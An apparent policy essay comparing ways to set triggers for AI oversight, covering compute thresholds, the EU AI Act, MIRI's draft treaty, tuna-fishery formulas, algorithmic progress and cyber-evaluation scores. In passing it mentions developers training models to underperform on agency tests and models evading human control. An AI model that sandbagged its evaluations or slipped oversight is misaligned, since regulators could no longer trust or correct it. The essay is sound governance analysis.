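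Neither reply helps much if the danger arises inside the company. Bello cites a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that when systems can automate AI research, developers will first use them in-house, where outsiders may not see them. An agency that reviewed models only before release would miss these systems, so its staff would need access during training and the power to stop a run. Someone who fears that a single run could produce an uncontrollable system will still want a limit on the run itself.

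Rival governments may also refuse to accept the experts' findings. The agency could use mixed teams and let other specialists check their reasoning, but the evidence is often secret. Anthropic withholds some of its weapons thresholds and results from the public, and shares the full assessment only with its testing partners. For nuclear risks, it relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives even the company only high-level results. A Chinese official would have to trust an American nuclear weapons agency's finding. Governments could share more about dangers where neither side has secrets to protect, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

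How much states need to trust the staff's judgment depends on what follows from a finding. Bello reports that by late October 2026, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission had backed the call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. The call proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A government that doubts the staff's finding would lose little by attending a meeting, but far more if the finding shut down its leading company's best model.

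Developers want to know how the rules will apply to them before they spend billions on training. In Kaplow's analysis, people follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires, and a standard may get its content only after they have acted. A company can calculate its FLOP in advance, but it cannot know how a panel will interpret an ambiguous human trial. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its threat scenarios and past decisions, and by giving a provisional opinion on a training plan.

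Some uncertainty about where the line falls may be useful. Cohere warns that a compute threshold encourages developers to game the number instead of reducing the risk. A company that knows exactly where the line is can train a dangerous model just below it. If staff judge each case against a general standard, a company's safest course is to stay well away from anything dangerous. Cautious companies would give up some harmless projects as a result, and a reckless one might go ahead in the hope of persuading the staff.

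## Designs that combine a number with judgment

Some laws and draft treaties use a numerical threshold to decide most cases but give officials some power to correct it, so that they can catch dangerous models below the threshold without reviewing every model separately.

The agency can still fall back on the number when the staff are overworked or the council is deadlocked, and the experts can spend their time on unusual cases, such as a mediocre model that used a great deal of computation or a small one that turns out to be dangerous. On Kaplow's reasoning, this also saves effort, because only the unusual cases need individual study. But the design needs both a sensible number and competent staff. Officials may also always defer to the number, or depart from it so often that companies cannot plan around it.

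To compare the designs, suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of a threshold of 10²⁵. The size is realistic, since Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about as much. Agency staff come to believe that the model can mount serious cyberattacks, for example by breaking into an electricity company's network without human help. Under a purely automatic trigger, the company would owe the agency nothing. If everything depended on staff judgment, the agency could act as soon as its experts reached that conclusion, provided they had some reason to examine the model.

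### A presumption that a company can rebut

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) pose "systemic risk". The companies may still sell these models but must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Officials presume that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless someone shows otherwise.

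The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will do so, so the notice may arrive before training ends. With the notice, the company may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For instance, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an inefficient method could point to poor test results.

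Below the threshold, officials must justify designating a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission may do so, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. This power is a catch-all for dangerous cases that no list or number covers. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of computation (Springlex, *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Officials may substitute estimates of cost, time or energy for the amount of computation. Later criteria include capability tests, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

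The threshold therefore decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays in the class and one at 5 × 10²⁴ stays out. If Righetti is right that failing a dangerous-capability test is better evidence of safety than passing one is of danger, tests will be more useful to companies that want a model above the threshold removed from the class than to officials who want to add a smaller one.

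In the invented case, the Commission would have to designate the model. The first three criteria would not help much, because the model is only moderately large, so officials would have to rely on the hacking tests. They would also have to show that its capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities, which might be difficult for a model that is dangerous at hacking and ordinary at everything else. If the Commission designated the model, the company could not ask for a reassessment for six months, and would then need new reasons. The designation would not affect other companies with models of the same size.

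The harder problem is finding the model. The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, so on a literal reading it also covers a company that discovers them in a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But a company that wants to avoid the extra duties has little reason to look for them. The Commission might first learn of the model from independent researchers, or after an attack.

Designation would not take the invented model off the market either. Restricting it would be a separate decision, with more evidence and probably more argument. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

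The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under an existing law. In early 2026 it seemed likely to try. An internal note made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and put aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 2023 threshold within months.

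The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the legislature amended other parts of the Act in 2026 and that the law will take full effect only in 2028. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Evidently, officials may leave a number unchanged even when the procedure for changing it is easy, at least while they also want to give companies some legal certainty. A change might not help with the invented model anyway. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ because too many ordinary models were crossing the old one, the invented model would be twenty times too small instead of two, and the Commission could reach it only by designating it.

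### Thresholds that staff may move

MIRI's draft treaty gives the staff more direct control over the number. Its two versions have different councils. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a broad council that votes by majority. Scher and colleagues replaced the broad council with a council of two, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that smaller council, which decides by unanimous consensus.

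| | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | Initially the United States and China |
| Ordinary changes to definitions | The staff propose them and a council majority approves | The staff make them, unless a council member vetoes |
| Urgent changes to thresholds | The Director-General makes them at once, for 30 days | The same |
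| Urgent changes after 30 days | Lapse unless the council approves, by majority if necessary | Lapse unless the council approves, with a veto for each member |
| Amendments to the treaty itself | Every member state accepts, or none objects within 90 days of a council recommendation | The council agrees by consensus |

Both versions let the Director-General make an urgent change when "inaction poses a security risk". The Director-General can use the same power to change how large a computer cluster owners may keep outside monitored sites and which research is forbidden. Companies still face a bright-line limit, but the Director-General applies a standard when deciding whether to change it.

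The versions differ in what happens after the 30 days. In the broader council, members have 24 hours to reach consensus before they vote. A decision needs only a majority of those present and voting, so with a quorum of ten, six votes could keep a lower threshold in place. The permanent members of the Security Council have seats on this council but no veto. In the smaller council, either government can end the change by withholding approval. *Article XIV* of the earlier version also keeps a majority vote for routine technical changes and requires unanimity only for fundamental ones.

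As worded, the second version oddly makes an urgent change harder to keep than a routine one. The urgent change expires unless the council approves it, while the routine change stands unless someone vetoes it. This may be deliberate, because Scher and colleagues want the technical staff to act quickly but also worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions for little benefit. They see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, though it makes tightening them just as hard after the first month.

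The draft has a better way than the EU's law of finding small but dangerous models. Companies that need approval for training runs above the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP must give the staff checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on request. The staff can also test finished models that companies trained within the limits. They use the results to decide whether to revise the thresholds, for example because developers are getting more capable models from the same amount of computation despite the ban on research.

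The invented model would be illegal under MIRI's own ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, so suppose that states adopted the draft with a ban at 10²⁵. The staff would have seen the training plan and could have tested a checkpoint. If the checkpoint had shown worrisome capabilities, they could have ordered a pause until they considered it safe to continue. Both versions allow such orders for a single run or a whole class of runs, but in the second version each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including a pause.

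The Director-General could also lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP immediately. This would stop other companies from repeating the run, but it would also block every harmless project between the two thresholds, and it would not recall the model if training had already finished. A designation like the EU's is more precise because it applies to one model. Lowering the threshold is better if the staff think the danger comes from a method others will soon copy.

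On day 30 the outcome would depend on the council's makeup. If the developer were American, the broader council could keep the lower threshold over US objections, but in the council of two the United States could let it lapse. The company could then resume training unless a separate pause order still applied. Neither version makes clear whether the Director-General could reissue the change on day 31. Without a limit on reissuing it, the Director-General could keep the lower threshold in place indefinitely.

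A thirty-day pause would still be useful, and the staff could use the time to show the council their evidence. The pause costs a developer money, but the developer can restart the run if the staff turn out to be wrong, whereas nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. Companies could fairly complain about planning billion-dollar projects around a limit that might drop suddenly, and the council would probably be less willing to listen to a Director-General who had already used the power for two false alarms.

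### Catch limits that follow a formula

States could instead agree on a formula that recalculates the limit from new measurements, as some fisheries bodies already do. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a yearly limit on the total catch. By 2011, the tuna's spawning stock had fallen to between 3% and 7% of its original size. Scientists had disagreed about the state of the stock and how to assess it, and members had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a limit. CCSBT describes this as a breakdown in its decision-making.

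The members responded with a management procedure, which fixes in advance the data that scientists will collect, how they will analyse it, and the formula that turns the results into a catch limit. They developed it from 2002 to 2011. Since nobody knew the true state of the stock, the scientists built computer models covering the plausible possibilities and tested candidate formulas on all of them, looking for one that would rebuild the stock even if some of their assumptions were wrong.

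The result was the Bali Procedure. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) aimed for a 70% chance of bringing the stock back to 20% of its original size by 2035. The catch limit would normally change every three years, by at least 100 tonnes and at most 3,000. One of the formula's two inputs was an aerial survey of young fish. In 2015 the commission decided to end the survey after 2017, and the formula could not run without it. According to CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure*, members therefore needed a replacement. In 2019 they adopted the Cape Town Procedure, which aims for a 50% chance of reaching 30% of the original size by 2035.

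The new formula is:

new limit = old limit × (1 + *C* + *A*) × *J*

*C* depends on how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of effort, *A* on the trend in adult fish, and *J* on the number of two-year-olds. Scientists estimate the number of adults by looking for parents, offspring and half-siblings in genetic samples. To estimate the number of two-year-olds, they take small tissue samples, release the fish, and count how many are in the next year's catch.

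CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the calculation for 2027 to 2029:

| Input | Range with no effect | Reading in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch for a given effort, four-year average | 0.45 to 1.42 | 1.99 | *C* = 0.361 |
| Trend in adult fish | At the growth rate needed for rebuilding | Slightly above it | *A* = 0.008 |
| Two-year-old fish, five-year average | 1 to 2.6 million | About 1.83 million | *J* = 1 |

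When the stock is well below its target, *C* is 0.9 times the proportion by which the catch rate exceeds the upper end of its range, or 0.9 × (1.99 / 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.361. The formula would therefore have raised the old limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes, a factor of about 1.37. The cap limited the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit was 23,647 tonnes.

The formula is deliberately lopsided in places. Before the cap applies, a shortage of young fish has a much larger effect than an abundance. If the number of two-year-olds fell to half the lower end of its range, *J* would be 0.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.35. If it rose to twice the upper end, *J* would be 2 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.19. An AI agency that feared misses more than false alarms could make its own formula lopsided in the same way.

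### When scientists may set the formula aside

Every year the scientific committee checks for what CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* calls "exceptional circumstances", which are situations the formula's designers did not allow for. Examples are missing data, a measurement outside the range for which the scientists tested the formula, or new knowledge about how the fish live. The committee then decides how serious the problem is. If the danger is that the limit is too high, it may treat the formula's result as an upper bound and recommend a cut based on an urgent new assessment. The rules apply only when the formula's result would be highly risky or inappropriate, and they forbid "tinkering" with the number. The commission makes the final decision.

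The committee has declared exceptional circumstances several times, but in the cases that CCSBT describes it did not change the formula's result. In 2012, the aerial survey found very few young fish, at the edge of the tested range. The scientists had already shown that the formula could handle low numbers, so they asked for more analysis instead of a lower limit. The committee also declared exceptional circumstances in 2025, because of changes to the tagging programme, and in 2026, because of an unusually high catch rate. It thought the risk to the stock was low, and CCSBT reports that the members adopted a limit of 23,647 tonnes in October.

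The results are encouraging. CCSBT puts the stock's reproductive capacity in 2026 at 28% of its original level, up from 23% in 2023, and members expect to reach the target by 2028 instead of 2035. The total catch is no longer the main source of conflict. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) describes members arguing about how to divide the catch between countries, while the total follows the formula almost routinely. However, the recovery does not prove that the formula worked, and these cases provide little evidence about whether scientists could persuade members to accept a painful cut when the formula called for an increase.

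Members of CCSBT can also depart from the formula themselves if they rely on information that it leaves out. ICCAT (2023), the equivalent commission for Atlantic tunas, adopted a stricter rule for two of its management areas. In those areas, the commission must adopt the formula's result unless its scientific committee identifies exceptional circumstances, so governments cannot reopen the question on their own.

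An AI agency could set its threshold with a formula along these lines. Each year, staff would run an agreed set of hacking tests on recent models, find the smallest amount of computation used for any model that passed, and set the threshold at half that amount. To protect companies from sudden changes, the formula could cut the threshold by at most half in a year. The invented model passes with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴. But the cap lets the threshold fall only from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ in the first year, so a second run of exactly the same size would still be legal for another year.

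The staff could then invoke exceptional circumstances, and they would have a good argument if nobody had expected such a small model to be so capable when the formula was tested. Otherwise, the slow adjustment would be part of what was agreed, and lowering the number might look like tinkering. The agency could choose a looser cap, but then a single faulty test could halt half the industry.

The tuna comparison also has limits. The scientists could test their formulas on simulated fish because they knew roughly how tuna grow and breed, and nobody has comparable models of AI progress. They took nine years to produce the first procedure and four to replace it after the decision to end one survey, and AI tests go out of date much faster. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the agency's tests, whereas tuna do not change their behaviour to influence the formula. People who catch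 animals can distort the data, however, as the International Whaling Commission (IWC) found.

### A formula that the whaling commission never put into effect

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, partly because scientific uncertainty kept its members from agreeing on catch limits. Its scientific committee then spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for setting safe limits. The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the formula as the main scientific part of a future system and barred anyone from adjusting it without the commission's instructions. But the resolution also forbade its use until members had agreed on the rest of the system, including a way to ensure that whalers kept to the limits. Members had just learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported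 its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales.

Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) never agreed on a scheme. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* describes twelve years of working-group talks on observers, satellite tracking, DNA registers, costs and animal welfare. In 2005 Japan proposed a complete scheme that would also have ended the moratorium. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The working group declared an impasse the following year.

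Some of these disputes were technical, but the members also disagreed about whether commercial whaling was acceptable at all, which a formula for safe catches could not settle. The tuna commission had an easier task because its members all wanted to keep fishing and needed the stock to recover. Governments that disagree about whether to slow AI down or race ahead may be more like the whaling commission's members. They could accept a formula as good science and still refuse to put it into effect.

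The effect of a deadlock depends on which rule applies until states agree. For whales, that rule was a catch limit of zero, so the commission's moratorium stayed in place. If states accepted a formula for AI but could not agree on inspections, and had no moratorium, the company could still release its hacking model even if the staff calculated that the threshold should fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

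## How algorithmic progress wears down a compute threshold

An unrevised compute threshold gets weaker every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. How fast they learn determines whether a threshold set in a treaty stays useful for a decade or goes out of date before all signatories have ratified it.

### Estimating the size of a run

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

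Inspectors can check the amount of computation a company declares against its hardware. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed take about 30 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the company declared ten days' worth of computation but the chips were busy for a month, it would need to explain the difference.

Neither calculation takes any account of how good the data and the training method are, and both keep improving.

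### How fast the number loses its meaning

Let *g* be the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. To keep covering the same capability after *t* years, the agency needs:

new threshold = original threshold / *g*ᵗ

MIRI used *g* = 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, in three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates *g* at about 6, which would lower the threshold to 4.6 × 10²² over the same period.

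For the later estimate, the team first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 tests. They then assumed that, among models built with the same recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training FLOP, *k* measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same *C* with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. *k* averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *g* = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

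By the same figures, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year if states froze training computation and did nothing else. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the team's scale and GPT-5, at a high setting, scored 2.65, so developers could make another gain of that size in about three and a half years without a larger training run.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is uncertain. The three Llama generations gave results from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain a year, and the newest alone implied about twentyfold. When the team looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. An older estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses for comparison, is at the slow end, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times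 a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall, in three years, to | Slip if revision takes two years | Time for a hundredfold gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | 8.9 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²² | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 9 | 1.4 × 10²² | 81 times | 2.1 years |

The third column shows the effect of a two-year delay in revising a threshold. If the council takes that long to revise a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who stays just within the limit can by then train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ on the newer estimate. The last column matters for MIRI's draft, which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict those below 10²². After 4.2 years of threefold annual gains, or 2.6 years of sixfold gains, a run too small to need approval could produce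 a model that would have required a banned run when the treaty was signed.

Some estimates are higher still. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks at how quickly developers match the capabilities of existing models with less computation. One commenter objected that models such as xAI's Grok 3 had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The objection seems right for an agency's purposes, because the agency needs to know how little computation the most efficient developer requires, and a wasteful model is a poor baseline for measuring that.

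A constant *g* is only an approximation. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. The gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with the older networks that transformers replaced. For tiny models, comparable to a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the combined efficiency gain was about 7.9 times. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, around 10²² FLOP, it was about 3,360 times. If that pattern holds, the formula exaggerates how quickly a home computer becomes dangerous, but a rate measured on small models would greatly understate progress in the largest runs.

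### What happened to the 10²⁶ threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that some of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that the total includes reinforcement learning.

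The American reporting rule of 2023 started at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and so does California's AI safety law. An agency with the same trigger would have missed most of a leading developer's models in 2026. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 is equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ using the methods of late 2023. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still be far more capable than any model the officials who set it expected it to cover.

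Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Anyone who used them to work out how much computation a capability requires would have set the threshold too high from the start, a problem separate from slow revision.

The disclosure covers only one company, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that a claim about "most" models does not rule out the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the trigger would have caught the strongest models and missed the ones just behind them. Nesov also thought the effect on treaties would depend on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need, which the disclosure does not show.

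Anthropic no longer thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is low enough. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) covers co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵, although it expects the change to affect it more than most developers. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or about 15 months if it grows sixfold each year. If 10²⁶ was right in late 2023, 10²⁵ was already too high by late 2026 at either rate.

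Computation still matters. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP implies that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. The other 99% covers everything else, including experiments and answering customers' questions, and a threshold for single training runs leaves most of that out.

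### Computation that the threshold misses

An agency can count reinforcement learning, and the definition of a training run in MIRI's draft includes it. But a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may add more capability than one spent on pretraining, or a different kind, so the total becomes harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, around the time when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. As Ho and colleagues found, anyone who had extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year. (A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, would leave out reinforcement learning altogether.)

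A training threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed per answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more in training. If the exchange also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ by using about ten times as much compute per answer. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with a hundred million users, but a government that wants help with one cyberattack could easily afford it. Scher and colleagues concede that this kind of progress could undermine their treaty if states adopt it too late, and that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures than controlling training.

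Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes an even bigger discrepancy. Suppose the larger model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the smaller one takes 10²⁴. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the smaller model counts as slightly more than 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues count only the operations that adjust a model's own parameters, which gives 10²⁴. Their draft also lets people keep using existing models, so many powerful ones would be available to learn from. Inspectors could stop this by leaving distillation off the list of approved techniques, but only if the run was large enough for them to see.

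Other disputes over counting matter less than distillation and longer answers, which can shift the result by a factor of ten or a hundred. In some models, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and the rule of thumb should count only those. Nesov's guesses about Claude depend partly on whether Anthropic trained with 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. A treaty can settle such questions by definition, and an error of a factor of two is smaller than a year's progress by either of Ho's estimates.

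### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

States could write the formula into the treaty and divide the threshold by three every year. Nobody would have to vote, and companies would know the limit years ahead. Unlike the tuna commission's formula, though, a fixed schedule would not respond to new measurements. If efficiency rose sixfold a year instead, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If the treaty assumed sixfold gains and efficiency only tripled each year, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years and would restrict many harmless projects.

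Even if a compute threshold falls at the right rate, it eventually applies to hobbyists. If MIRI's approval threshold were cut threefold each year, it would drop from 10²² to 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years. A gaming computer with a tenth of the speed of an H100 could pass the lowered threshold in 43 days of continuous work, or in just over five days if the cuts were sixfold. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one after three years at the slower rate.

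Cheaper hardware adds to the effect of algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Combined with threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, this makes a given capability almost four times cheaper every year. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

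The threshold would become hard to enforce long before then. A hidden container with 100 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold were cut sixfold each year, after three years it would be 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, which the same container could reach in five and a half days.

Smaller companies would also object, as the American debate over a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP shows. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic revealed that some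 frontier models had used less than a tenth of that figure. Sacks is still right that each cut to the threshold brings in companies with less money for lawyers and safety staff. How much this matters depends on whether they face a reporting requirement or a ban.

### Stopping the research

The research restrictions in MIRI's draft aim to hold *g* close to 1 instead, and also cover work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea. They defend it because a schedule can deal only with steady progress. A schedule would be useless against another invention on the scale of the transformer, which might come with little warning, or against an approach other than deep learning that needed far less computation.

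To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. This is more realistic than it sounds because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

The drawbacks would still be serious. Society would lose cheaper and better AI along with dangerous AI, and a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well for a general one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

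The ban also depends on humans continuing to do the research. MIRI warned that the ban would be harder to verify if AI systems capable of AI research became widespread. McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI does more of the work. The draft lets people keep their existing models, so someone could use one to develop better training methods on a small, legal cluster. Officials would have no team to interview, and there might be no employee to blow the whistle. This looks like a more serious weakness in late 2026 than it did when MIRI wrote the draft a year earlier.

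Plan A, another proposal for a pause, would instead make developers publish their algorithmic advances. According to backslashN, the reasoning is that publication is safe as long as the agency monitors every cluster large enough to use the advances. Anthropic's figures suggest that smaller clusters may be enough. Another participant in the discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

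### Letting staff revise the number

Staff can lower a threshold when the evidence changes, without committing to a rate in advance. To keep it from becoming more than double what it should be, they would have to revise it every seven or eight months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and every four or five months if it grows sixfold. If only an annual conference could revise the threshold, it would be three to six times what it should be by the time delegates met. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of a revision every couple of months is therefore less extreme than it first appears.

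The staff would also need to notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. When the noise was realistic and the acceleration affected every model, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, so someone would still have to decide whether an acceleration was real before lowering the limit for a whole industry.

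Good data would be harder to get. Companies usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a drawback. An agency would need the power to demand such figures, including for training runs below its main threshold, because small but capable models are the best evidence that the threshold has become too high. MIRI's draft provides for this by requiring a report on every run above 10²² FLOP. Under a treaty with a single trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP, the staff would lack the information they need to correct the trigger.

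### Why compute may still work as a filter

A compute threshold used as a ban has to track danger fairly precisely, because one set six times too high allows some of the models it was meant to prevent. A threshold used as a filter only has to bring the right models to the staff's attention. Compute can still serve as a filter because companies know in advance how much they will use, and more of it produces a better model when the method stays the same.

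The filter should be set low, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a dangerous model that nobody examines. Staff would then have many models to look at. The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so staff would give most of them a quick first check and fully evaluate only those that do surprisingly well.

The agency could apply a second filter to companies instead of models. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on computation and infrastructure is easy to identify, however small its individual training runs are. Staff could examine all its important models, including distilled ones and those it uses only internally. This would have covered Anthropic in 2026 whether or not a particular Claude model passed 10²⁶. The filter would miss a small company that copies published methods, trains below the threshold and lets its model compute for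 a long time on each answer.

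## Fixed evaluation scores as treaty triggers

A trigger based on test scores could cover a small, efficient model that falls below any compute threshold. A treaty might bar companies from releasing any model that scores above 70% on an agreed hacking test. For that clause to work automatically, states would have to agree before testing on almost everything that could affect the score.

### What the clause has to fix

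Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much a treaty would have to settle before using a score as a trigger. The institute runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives results for a newer version of the model.

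| The clause must name | AISI's choice in April | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview failed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower |
| The version of the model | An early version of Mythos Preview | The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| Tools and effort | Network access and up to 100 million tokens | Scores were still rising at that limit |
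| The pass mark | None, since AISI was only measuring | One full completion would catch Mythos Preview alone, while an average of 16 steps would also catch Claude Opus 4.6 |

The clause must also specify who runs the evaluation. A developer that tests its own model can choose the test conditions, but an agency could run the evaluation only if it had a right to use unreleased models with their safeguards switched off.

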